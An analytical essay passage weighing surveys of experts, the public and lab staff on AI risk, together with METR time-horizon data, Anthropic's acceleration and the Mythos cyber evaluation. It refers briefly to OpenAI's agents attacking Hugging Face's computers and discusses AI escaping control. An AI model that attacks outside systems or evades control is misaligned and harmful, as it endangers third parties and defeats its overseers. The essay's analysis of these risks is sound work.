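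Anthropic's delay partly served its own interests, since one purpose was to protect the model's weights, the company's most valuable property. Investors did not seem to mind the delay. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. One morning's trading can have many causes, but the delay is much weaker evidence of sacrifice than Kokotajlo's refusal to sign.

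### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* discusses critically. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, raised the same objection in September 2026. She told the Associated Press that AI companies were more comfortable discussing unproven threats than surveillance, environmental damage or war, and pointed out that armed forces already use AI systems to kill people.

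*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether reading about extinction from AI makes people care less about AI's immediate harms. The researchers ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited all participants through Prolific, balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, and registered their hypotheses in advance.

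One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep them consistent. Participants in February rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Those in May rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how great their impact would be, and those in June rated all three.

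The extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, in both February and June. The belief that AI could cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in February and 0.12 in June, though the June rise could have been chance. People worried more about immediate harms throughout, and in June every group rated them as more likely than existential ones.

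One result did support the critics. In May, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.051). The larger June experiment showed no such drop.

The experiments are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines does not make people less worried about other things. They are much weaker evidence about institutions. Newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time, so a hearing on superintelligence may replace one on surveillance even if every senator cares about both. The experiments also did not test the effect of months of such coverage.

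Warnings of extinction may be a poor way to distract the public in any case. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that messages about extinction had failed to mobilise the public for long, and that concern rose more when people heard about jobs, relationships and mental health. Ten months later, Coxon's thread showed that a warning of extinction can at least attract enormous attention.

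### Evidence that does not depend on motive

Some of the people offering reassurance also have financial interests. Yann LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company that Alexander values at $3 billion. Jensen Huang, who spoke in September against slowing down, heads Nvidia, which sells AI chips. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump who blames calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", is a venture capitalist. If a financial interest were enough to discredit a warning, it would discredit these people's reassurances too. Such an interest is a reason to check a claim against evidence other than the speaker's word.

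Incidents that affect outsiders are one source of such evidence. Because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's computers, people with no reason to advertise OpenAI could examine what had happened. Sean O'Kane, another TechCrunch editor, thought the recent incidents did not look like packaged publicity. To him, the companies seemed not to have fully grasped how their own models behave.

The documents a company must file when it sells shares are also more informative than an essay, because investors can sue over misleading statements. They reveal more about what the company knows than about how likely a disaster is, since lawyers tend to list even remote risks.

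Inspectors with access to unreleased models could test the warnings more directly. If ordinary precautions contained a model that staff had called uncontrollable, the warnings would look exaggerated, even if the staff were sincere.

Karpf doubts that evaluators whom a company invites in could do this job. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level posts at around $400,000 a year, and expects that an evaluator working alongside its staff for a fifth of that would eventually apply for one. Evaluators' independence would be just as doubtful if the industry's own funders paid them comparable salaries. He compares the arrangement to Enron's with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, and notes that supervisors work inside banks only because the government requires it. Evaluators would be more credible if their money came from outside the industry and its funders, and if the law gave them a right to enter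 companies and publish what they found, so that a company could not remove them for an unwelcome finding.

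## Are insiders really more worried than the public?

Resignations and open letters show that some lab staff are worried, but they don't show whether insiders as a group are more worried than the public. Answering that requires surveys that ask different groups the same questions. Most such surveys compare the public with AI experts, few of whom build frontier models, and which group appears more worried depends on the question.

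### Hopeful experts and a wary public

Between August and October 2024, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts. Fifty-six percent of the experts expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. Fifty-one percent of the public were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15 percent of the experts. Seventy-six percent of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24 percent of the public. Another 43 percent of the public expected AI to harm them, and a third were unsure.

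Similar shares of the experts and the public were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI (70 and 66 percent) and about biased decisions (55 percent each). The two groups differed much more over job losses, which highly concerned 56 percent of the public but 25 percent of the experts. The experts were nearly twice as likely as the public to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers, so their lower concern can't come simply from expecting AI to do less.

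Fifty-five percent of the public and 57 percent of the experts wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. Wanting this is quite different from fearing that AI will escape human control. Someone who dislikes employers using AI to screen job applications wants more control in Pew's sense, but may never have thought about a system that nobody can stop. Majorities of both groups also worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much, and had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly.

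The podcaster Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Pew's Eileen Yam about the surveys in September 2025, also pointed out that 51 percent of experts would trust AI with important decisions, compared with 13 percent of the public. People who expected to lose control of AI would probably not want to hand it important decisions. The experts also overestimated how often other people used AI. Nearly 80 percent thought Americans interacted with it at least several times a day, but only 27 percent of adults said they did.

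The experts' views differed by gender and employer. Sixty-three percent of the men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36 percent of the women. Sixty percent of those at universities had little or no confidence in companies to act responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at private companies. The private-company group is the closest Pew came to surveying lab staff, and its answers suggest that people who work at companies trust them more. But most of those companies may have had nothing to do with frontier models.

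Pew's survey found that experts expected more good from AI than the public did. It does not show that they were less afraid of a catastrophe, because none of its main findings concerned human extinction or AI escaping control. A researcher can expect AI to cure cancer and also think there is a one in ten chance that it kills everyone.

Experts outside the United States may be gloomier. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of 76 AI practitioners from academia and industry and 212 members of the public. Most respondents lived in Europe. Fifty-one percent of the practitioners expected AI's long-term effect on society to be negative, though the public was again more negative, at 77 percent. Participants were recruited through university mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange website, and 30 percent of the public sample worked in technology, so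 neither group represents a wider population. Still, the results make it harder to assume that people who work on AI are optimistic about it.

### What the AI Index made of the gap

The *AI Index Report 2026*, published in April 2026 by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), brought Pew's comparison to a wider audience. According to its public opinion chapter, experts and the American public "disagree on nearly everything about AI's future", except that both groups expected AI to damage elections and personal relationships. For medical care, 84 percent of experts and 44 percent of the public expected a positive effect. The figures were 69 and 21 percent for the economy, and 73 and 23 percent for how people do their jobs. Only 11 percent of experts and 9 percent of the public expected AI to be good for elections.

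These were Pew's figures from 2024, and "nearly everything" leaves out the agreement Pew found on personal control and regulation. The Next Web's headline called the gap "widening", but Pew had surveyed both groups only once for this comparison, so its data can't show whether their views were moving apart.

The chapter also compared public and expert forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). On questions about AI's capabilities, the public's forecasts matched the experts' in only 9 percent of cases. Where they differed, the public expected slower progress 71 percent of the time. The chapter's highlights mistakenly give 80 percent as the experts' forecast for the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist by 2030, compared with 10 percent for the public. The main text gives the experts' forecast as 18 percent, which fits the gap of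 8.2 points reported elsewhere in the chapter.

The public expected more of AI than the experts did on one question that has since been answered. LEAP's second wave, held in August and September 2025, asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematics problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts and 1,022 members of the public took part. The public gave the higher probability, and in 2026 a mathematician working with Claude proved one of the problems, the Riemann hypothesis. One success doesn't make the public better forecasters, but it is a reason not to treat the experts' forecasts as the correct answers.

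### How important people expect AI to be

LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, which helps with some of the usual weaknesses of expert surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists these as framing effects, selection bias and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number or scenario one sees. A repeated panel can still be unrepresentative, but researchers can tell whether a change in the results comes from members changing their minds or from different people answering.

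Besides the experts and superforecasters, LEAP surveys about 1,400 members of the public, most of whom had been especially engaged participants in earlier research. The institute weights their answers to match the US population. Weighting can correct for having too many graduates or too few older people, but it can't correct for leaving out people who would never take a long survey about the future.

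Each wave has a theme. Wave 4 was about whether AI would speed up its own development, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Wave 8 (20 April to 11 May 2026) returned to a question from the first wave about how important AI would be by 2040.

Panellists answered on the Technological Richter Scale, the forecaster Nate Silver's ten-level ranking of technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 (the century), agriculture at level 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10 (the epoch). Each panellist divided 100 percent of probability among the levels, and their expected level is the average weighted by those probabilities. Someone who gave levels 7 and 8 a 50 percent chance each would have an expected level of 7.5.

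The experts' mean forecast rose from 7.86 in the first wave to 8.06, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The superforecasters' mean rose further, from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. The experts now expect AI to be slightly bigger than electricity, while the public expects something closer to credit cards. These changes are small given nine months of rapid progress. About three quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, and 11 percent lowered it by more than a level.

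The scale measures how large AI's effect is, not whether that effect is good. A technology that ended civilisation would rank near the top, so someone who gives a high forecast could be hopeful or afraid.

In Wave 8 of LEAP, 69.8 percent of superforecasters thought AI's effect on the United States over 20 years would be positive, compared with 57.5 percent of experts and 42.0 percent of the public. The experts' figure is almost the same as Pew's 56 percent, but the public's is 25 points higher than Pew's 17 percent. The gap between experts and the public is therefore about 16 points in LEAP, compared with 39 in Pew's survey.

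Americans probably didn't warm to AI that much between 2024 and 2026, since Gallup and other pollsters found their mood getting worse. The engaged sample is a more likely explanation, though differences in how the two surveys presented the question may have contributed. Pew's random sample is the better guide to how the public feels, while LEAP is more useful for showing what people forecast when they are willing to think about probabilities.

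The groups also differed on how soon AI could do long tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures software tasks by how long a human expert would take to complete them. The median expert expected a model to succeed on 80 percent of eight-hour tasks by 2030. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037.

All three groups may have underestimated near-term progress. They expected models to manage tasks of 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, slightly above the public's median forecast of 3 hours for December.

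### Forecasts of catastrophe

In Wave 9, held between 19 May and 10 June 2026, panellists estimated the chance that AI would, before the end of 2050, cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reported median forecasts of 62 percent for experts, 70 percent for superforecasters and 35 percent for the public.

On this question the experts look more worried than the public, although the threshold is low enough that a single train crash could meet it. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, neither of which requires AI to escape human control.

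The institute also asked about a much worse outcome, an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. It asked for separate forecasts depending on how fast AI develops up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The institute's summary gives the medians for experts only.

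| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Most of these experts expect AI to be good for the country, yet they forecast an alarming one in ten chance of hundreds of millions of deaths or more. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two thirds of the risk of such a catastrophe to AI and the rest to nuclear war, pandemics and all other causes.

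Superforecasters have sometimes been much less worried than experts about an AI catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reviews a 2022 contest in which 169 superforecasters and specialists debated long-term dangers. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that an AI catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was about 2 percent, and the specialists' was 12 percent. Part of the difference may come from who took part, since 42 percent of the specialists had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, which pays a lot of attention to AI risk, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. By mid-2025, 38 of the contest's shorter-term questions had answers, and the two groups had been about equally accurate, which gives little reason to prefer either estimate for 2100.

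The public's estimates for such remote events are even harder to use. In research connected with the same contest, the public's median estimate of existential risk fell from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million when the researchers changed how they asked. The form of the question probably influenced people who had no settled number in mind.

People can also worry about an outcome they consider unlikely. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73 percent of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, yet LEAP's public put the chance of an AI disaster that killed 50 people at only 35 percent. The two samples differ, but the same person could honestly give both answers.

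Wave 10, held between 16 June and 7 July, covered benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected American life expectancy to rise from 79 years now to 95 by 2100 if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. Rapid progress would also mean about 1.1 million fewer deaths a year from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria by 2050. As a group, the experts have both their highest hopes and their greatest fears about rapid progress.

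Waves 8 to 10 all closed before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so they can't show how experts reacted to it. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 77 percent of the public chose one or the other. The questions were different, but a majority of researchers favouring slowing or stopping doesn't fit well with the contented experts in Pew's survey.

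### The dispute over "rapid progress"

In an early survey, LEAP asked experts what percentage of its panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of the progress made. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, originally described the average answer, 23 percent, as the chance experts gave that the world in 2030 would most closely match the rapid scenario. Yarrow Bouchard, a reader of the report, noticed the error, and titotal, a blogger on the Effective Altruism Forum, then explained it in detail.

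The answers to these two questions can differ widely. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90 percent of the panel to recognise it. If it doesn't, she expects 20 percent to choose "rapid" anyway. Her best estimate of the share choosing "rapid" is then 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36 percent, well above the 23 percent chance she gives to rapid progress.

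The question was three and a half pages long, and titotal suspected that many panellists had given their own probability of rapid progress instead of answering it. One superforecaster admitted doing so. Nobody can tell how many others did, so the 23 percent figure is very hard to interpret.

The institute corrected the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. The report now states that the average expert thought 23 percent of panellists would choose the rapid scenario. The institute defended the question itself, arguing that the answers can be scored. In 2030 the institute can count the panellists' votes and see who predicted them well, whereas people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, said the error had no large effect on the main findings. This seems fair, since the dispute concerned one of 18 questions.

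Bouchard also raised an objection that the correction does not address. Even the slow scenario had household robots making coffee and loading dishwashers in some homes by the end of 2030. A panellist who thought that unlikely had no slower option to choose, and such an ambitious baseline may have made the faster scenarios seem more plausible.

The dispute also prevents anyone from combining the table's two rows of catastrophe forecasts into a single estimate of the risk. That would require knowing how likely experts think rapid progress is, which the 23 percent figure can't provide.

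The institute's short summaries have also drawn complaints. After Wave 5, Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that a blog post had left out the full report's qualifications about when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it had a financial interest in the answer.

### The missing survey of lab staff

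There seems to be no published survey of a representative sample of lab staff on whether they expect AI to do good or fear that it will escape control, so their average view is unknown. Studies of AI experts reveal little about it because few participants work at frontier companies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk, of whom only nine said they worked at one. LEAP's launch panel included 20 people from a short list of leading companies, too few to conclude much about the staff of any one company.

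In April 2023 Conjecture, a small AI safety start-up, asked its employees how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Twenty-three people answered. Conjecture exists because its founders were worried about AI, so these answers are a poor guide to opinion at OpenAI or Google, but the survey shows that polling employees is easy. A frontier company could do the same, preferably through an outside pollster, with anonymous answers and wording that Pew or LEAP has already used.

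Most of the evidence on insiders' views comes from people who chose to speak. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes leading researchers who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent, 20 percent or sometimes far higher. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

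These people are more worried than the typical AI expert. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 percent. The median LEAP expert, even assuming rapid progress, gave a 5 percent chance of a less deadly catastrophe by 2050. But Hubinger and Nanda both work on making AI safe, and colleagues who build or sell products might answer very differently.

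Jacob Coxon told the BBC that the people still at the laboratories were frightened too, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). He knew many of them, but people tend to confide in colleagues who share their fears, so his account may overstate how common the fear is. Workers who say nothing may also be worried. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reported on a study in which AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns for fear of harming their reputations. The study covered AI workers in general, so its findings may not apply to the frontier companies.

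### Three measures of worry

The table shows the groups' answers on what AI will be able to do, whether it will be good for the United States, and how likely it is to cause a disaster. The first and last columns give median forecasts from LEAP.

| Group | Expected capability: 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | Expected benefit: share expecting a positive effect over 20 years | Fear of catastrophe: chance of a major AI harm event by 2050 |
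|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 2037 | 17% (Pew), 42.0% (LEAP) | 35% |
| AI experts | 2030 | 56% (Pew), 57.5% (LEAP) | 62% |
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 69.8% (LEAP) | 70% |
| Lab staff | Not known | Not known | Not known; some who speak publicly put extinction at 10% or more |

Experts and superforecasters are more likely than the public to worry about how quickly AI is advancing. The public is clearly the most pessimistic about whether AI will benefit the country. But in the last column, the public forecasts the fewest disasters, even though most Americans tell pollsters that they fear for human survival.

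The public thus expects the least from AI and also likes it the least. Superforecasters are the most optimistic group in the table, but they would be the most pessimistic if people feared AI in proportion to how powerful they thought it would become.

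## Do lab staff see progress that outsiders cannot?

Lab staff may know more than other people about where AI is heading for two reasons. The first is a release gap between the best unreleased model, which nobody outside the company can use, and the best public one. The second is a usage gap between what the best public models can do and what most people do with the models they have. People with some money and patience can narrow the usage gap for themselves, but they depend on the companies to close the release gap.

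### How far ahead unreleased models are

Outside evaluations help to measure the release gap. METR (2026) recorded its observations on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them on 9 November, so Anthropic had a working version at least 47 days before METR's summary appeared. METR judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks where a computer can check the result, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

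Mathematics provides the clearest public evidence of what unreleased models can do. Besides the Claude model behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Mills mentions an unreleased OpenAI model that helped produce hundreds of proofs. Other mathematicians can check a proof without using the model or trusting the company, so these results are much stronger evidence than anonymous staff testimony.

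They still don't show how large the gap is. A mathematician at Anthropic was working with the model, and a company can let a model spend far longer on one problem than a customer could afford. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough guess that AI companies use their models with 10,000 times more computing power than ordinary users do. If that guess is even close, some of what looks like a better model is the result of more computing power.

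### What most people use

About half of American adults do not use chatbots, and users mostly want help with everyday matters. In September 2025 OpenAI published a study, conducted with the Harvard economist David Deming, of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. Nearly three quarters of the messages were unrelated to work, and only 4.2 percent were about computer programming.

Most users rarely see AI do the things it has improved at fastest. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics. Answers in both fields are easy to check automatically, which suits reinforcement learning. A person who asks for recipes and help with emails may notice little change from one year to the next.

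Many people also use weaker models than they could. In August 2025 Sam Altman wrote that fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's free users had been using reasoning models on a given day, compared with 7 percent of subscribers to its basic paid plan. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI had offered them for almost a year. After the company released GPT-5, which switched to reasoning automatically, the shares rose to 7 percent of free users and 24 percent of subscribers. These figures are old by AI standards, but they suggest that most people who formed their opinion of chatbots in early 2025 had never seen the best public models at work.

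OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers run coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers' agents used as much as $23,000 of computing a day.

Even someone who closed the usage gap completely would find that AI has limits. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two ranked highest on Epoch AI's capability index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

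### Measuring progress by the length of tasks

METR publishes a measure of how difficult a task AI models can do, so outsiders do not have to rely on impressions. If a model has a 50 percent time horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model usually finishes such tasks several times faster than a person, so the horizon doesn't measure how long it can work unattended.

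METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model on each task six times and fits a curve to the results. The curve has this form:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, H is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, p is one half for any b. If H is two hours and b is 1, the model has an 80 percent chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20 percent chance of completing an eight-hour one.

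Real results are less smooth than the curve. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks close to its horizon, it succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and succeeded some of the time on the rest.

METR first reported in March 2025 that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The horizon has grown faster with more recent models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model at the end of 2025, at 320 minutes (5 hours 20 minutes). If the horizon doubles every d days, it will be 320 × 2^(n/d) minutes after n days. The table applies this formula to METR's three estimates of the doubling time.

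| Models used for the trend | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Horizon one year after Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | about 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | about 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | about 92 hours |

The three forecasts differ almost fivefold, although all of them come from the same organisation's data.

The starting point is uncertain too. METR's error range for Opus 4.5 was just under 3 hours to just over 12. For its successor, Opus 4.6, METR estimated about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

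The ranges are wide because METR has too few long tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) notes that its about 230 tasks take people from one second to more than 20 hours, and none takes over 30 hours. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent, from 138 to 214 minutes, when METR changed its tasks and testing software.

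Independent analysts have found the overall trend more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

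METR's tasks also make AI look somewhat more capable than it is, because they come with clear instructions and a computer can score the results. In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially but models did worse when a task required judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful.

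If the horizon doubles every 131 days, a company seven weeks ahead has a model with a horizon roughly 30 percent longer than the best public one. This is a real advantage, but well short of the "far more powerful" unreleased models that Mills's sources described. If those descriptions are accurate, companies must be holding some models back for much longer than seven weeks, or their internal progress must have sped up.

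### What outsiders found inside the companies

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this on interviews with around 15 employees and on internal data about test scores, computing power and the use of AI. It had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026.

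Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on an index combining many tests had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain.

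Outsiders would have struggled to see this. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone are consistent with steady progress apart from a single jump at Mythos, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. The findings surprised even Tom Davidson, who studies whether AI could speed up its own development. He wrote that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised and was improving faster, which he calls a strong reason to expect full automation sooner (Davidson (2026), *Updates from METR report*).

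Anthropic's own staff were not certain either. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, though it had not yet doubled the pace. A private version of that report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

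Outsiders still cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. METR wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

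Data from other companies make AI look considerably less capable. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts based on METR's measure with records of how AI performs on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For the most capable models at the start of September, extrapolating METR's trend gave an 80 percent time horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculated that this was 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). He also found that the gap was growing.

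Naam's comparison has weaknesses. The 26.7 hours comes from converting scores on a different index into time horizons, and METR did not measure it directly. Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, may be well ahead of OpenAI and Google. Still, the difference is too large to ignore, and METR has found that models do much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a computer scores it.

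AI's uneven ability across tasks probably explains much of the conflict between METR's findings and Naam's. Udinmwen reported that OpenAI's agents, working without human help, completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs trained models. Anthropic could be making very fast progress on well-specified problems while its staff, like OpenAI's, still spend their days correcting AI's work on everything else.

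### Checking the warning about Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude Mythos Preview was a leap forward in hacking, a claim that outsiders could partly check. An attacker needs to find vulnerabilities, which are flaws they could use, and to write exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. Anthropic described a leap in both skills. It had decided that the model's hacking ability made it too dangerous to release, so on 7 April it gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing to help them secure their software.

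Sceptics objected that they had to take Anthropic's claims about Mythos on trust. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted one who suspected the claims were "overhyped" because Anthropic would not let people evaluate the model for themselves. It was also unclear how much human help the model had received.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did have access to Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up from earlier ones and reported a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. But the journalist Quinn reported for the technology site Digit that AISI could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

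Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered the public evidence in June and combined about 15 cybersecurity tests into one index. Most of the tests measure how well a model writes exploits. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

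Some critics argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, which was already public. Epoch found that this was roughly true of an early version, but Anthropic's partners had received a much stronger one. Several of the tests also couldn't distinguish the two models because both scored close to the maximum. The critics reasoned sensibly from the results they had, but the release gap led them to compare the wrong version.

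The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was much less clear. Recorded serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations were 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. Project Glasswing included up to $100 million of free use of the model, so the increase may be weaker support for Anthropic than it looks. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if companies had spent as much on running them.

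Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, may have been the most demanding test because many people and AI tools had already examined its code. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems to "any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. Epoch concluded that models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview mainly improved on them by raising fewer false alarms and better identifying which flaws were serious.

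Anthropic was therefore right about exploits, but its claims about finding flaws were harder to support. Outsiders needed about two months to work this out, and could do so only because Anthropic had let some organisations test the model and publish results.

### Who has predicted progress better

If lab staff can see further ahead than outsiders, their predictions of what will happen by a given date should come true more often. Nobody seems to have scored the two groups on the same questions, but there are some individual predictions to compare.

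Outsiders have often underestimated AI progress. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that by 2025 AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top secondary-school students. AI specialists gave 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The specialists were not a sample of lab staff, so their better forecast is weak evidence of how well insiders predict progress.

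Even people who study AI progress for a living have made forecasts that were too cautious. On 14 January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Less than two months later, after METR had estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, Cotra, who by then worked at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative". She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because the error range was so wide.

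Some insiders have instead expected progress too soon. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months, and that it might be writing essentially all of it within a year. He was right about the direction but too early, even for his own company. In June 2026, well after both dates, Anthropic, which is among the heaviest users of AI anywhere, said that AI was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to its codebase.

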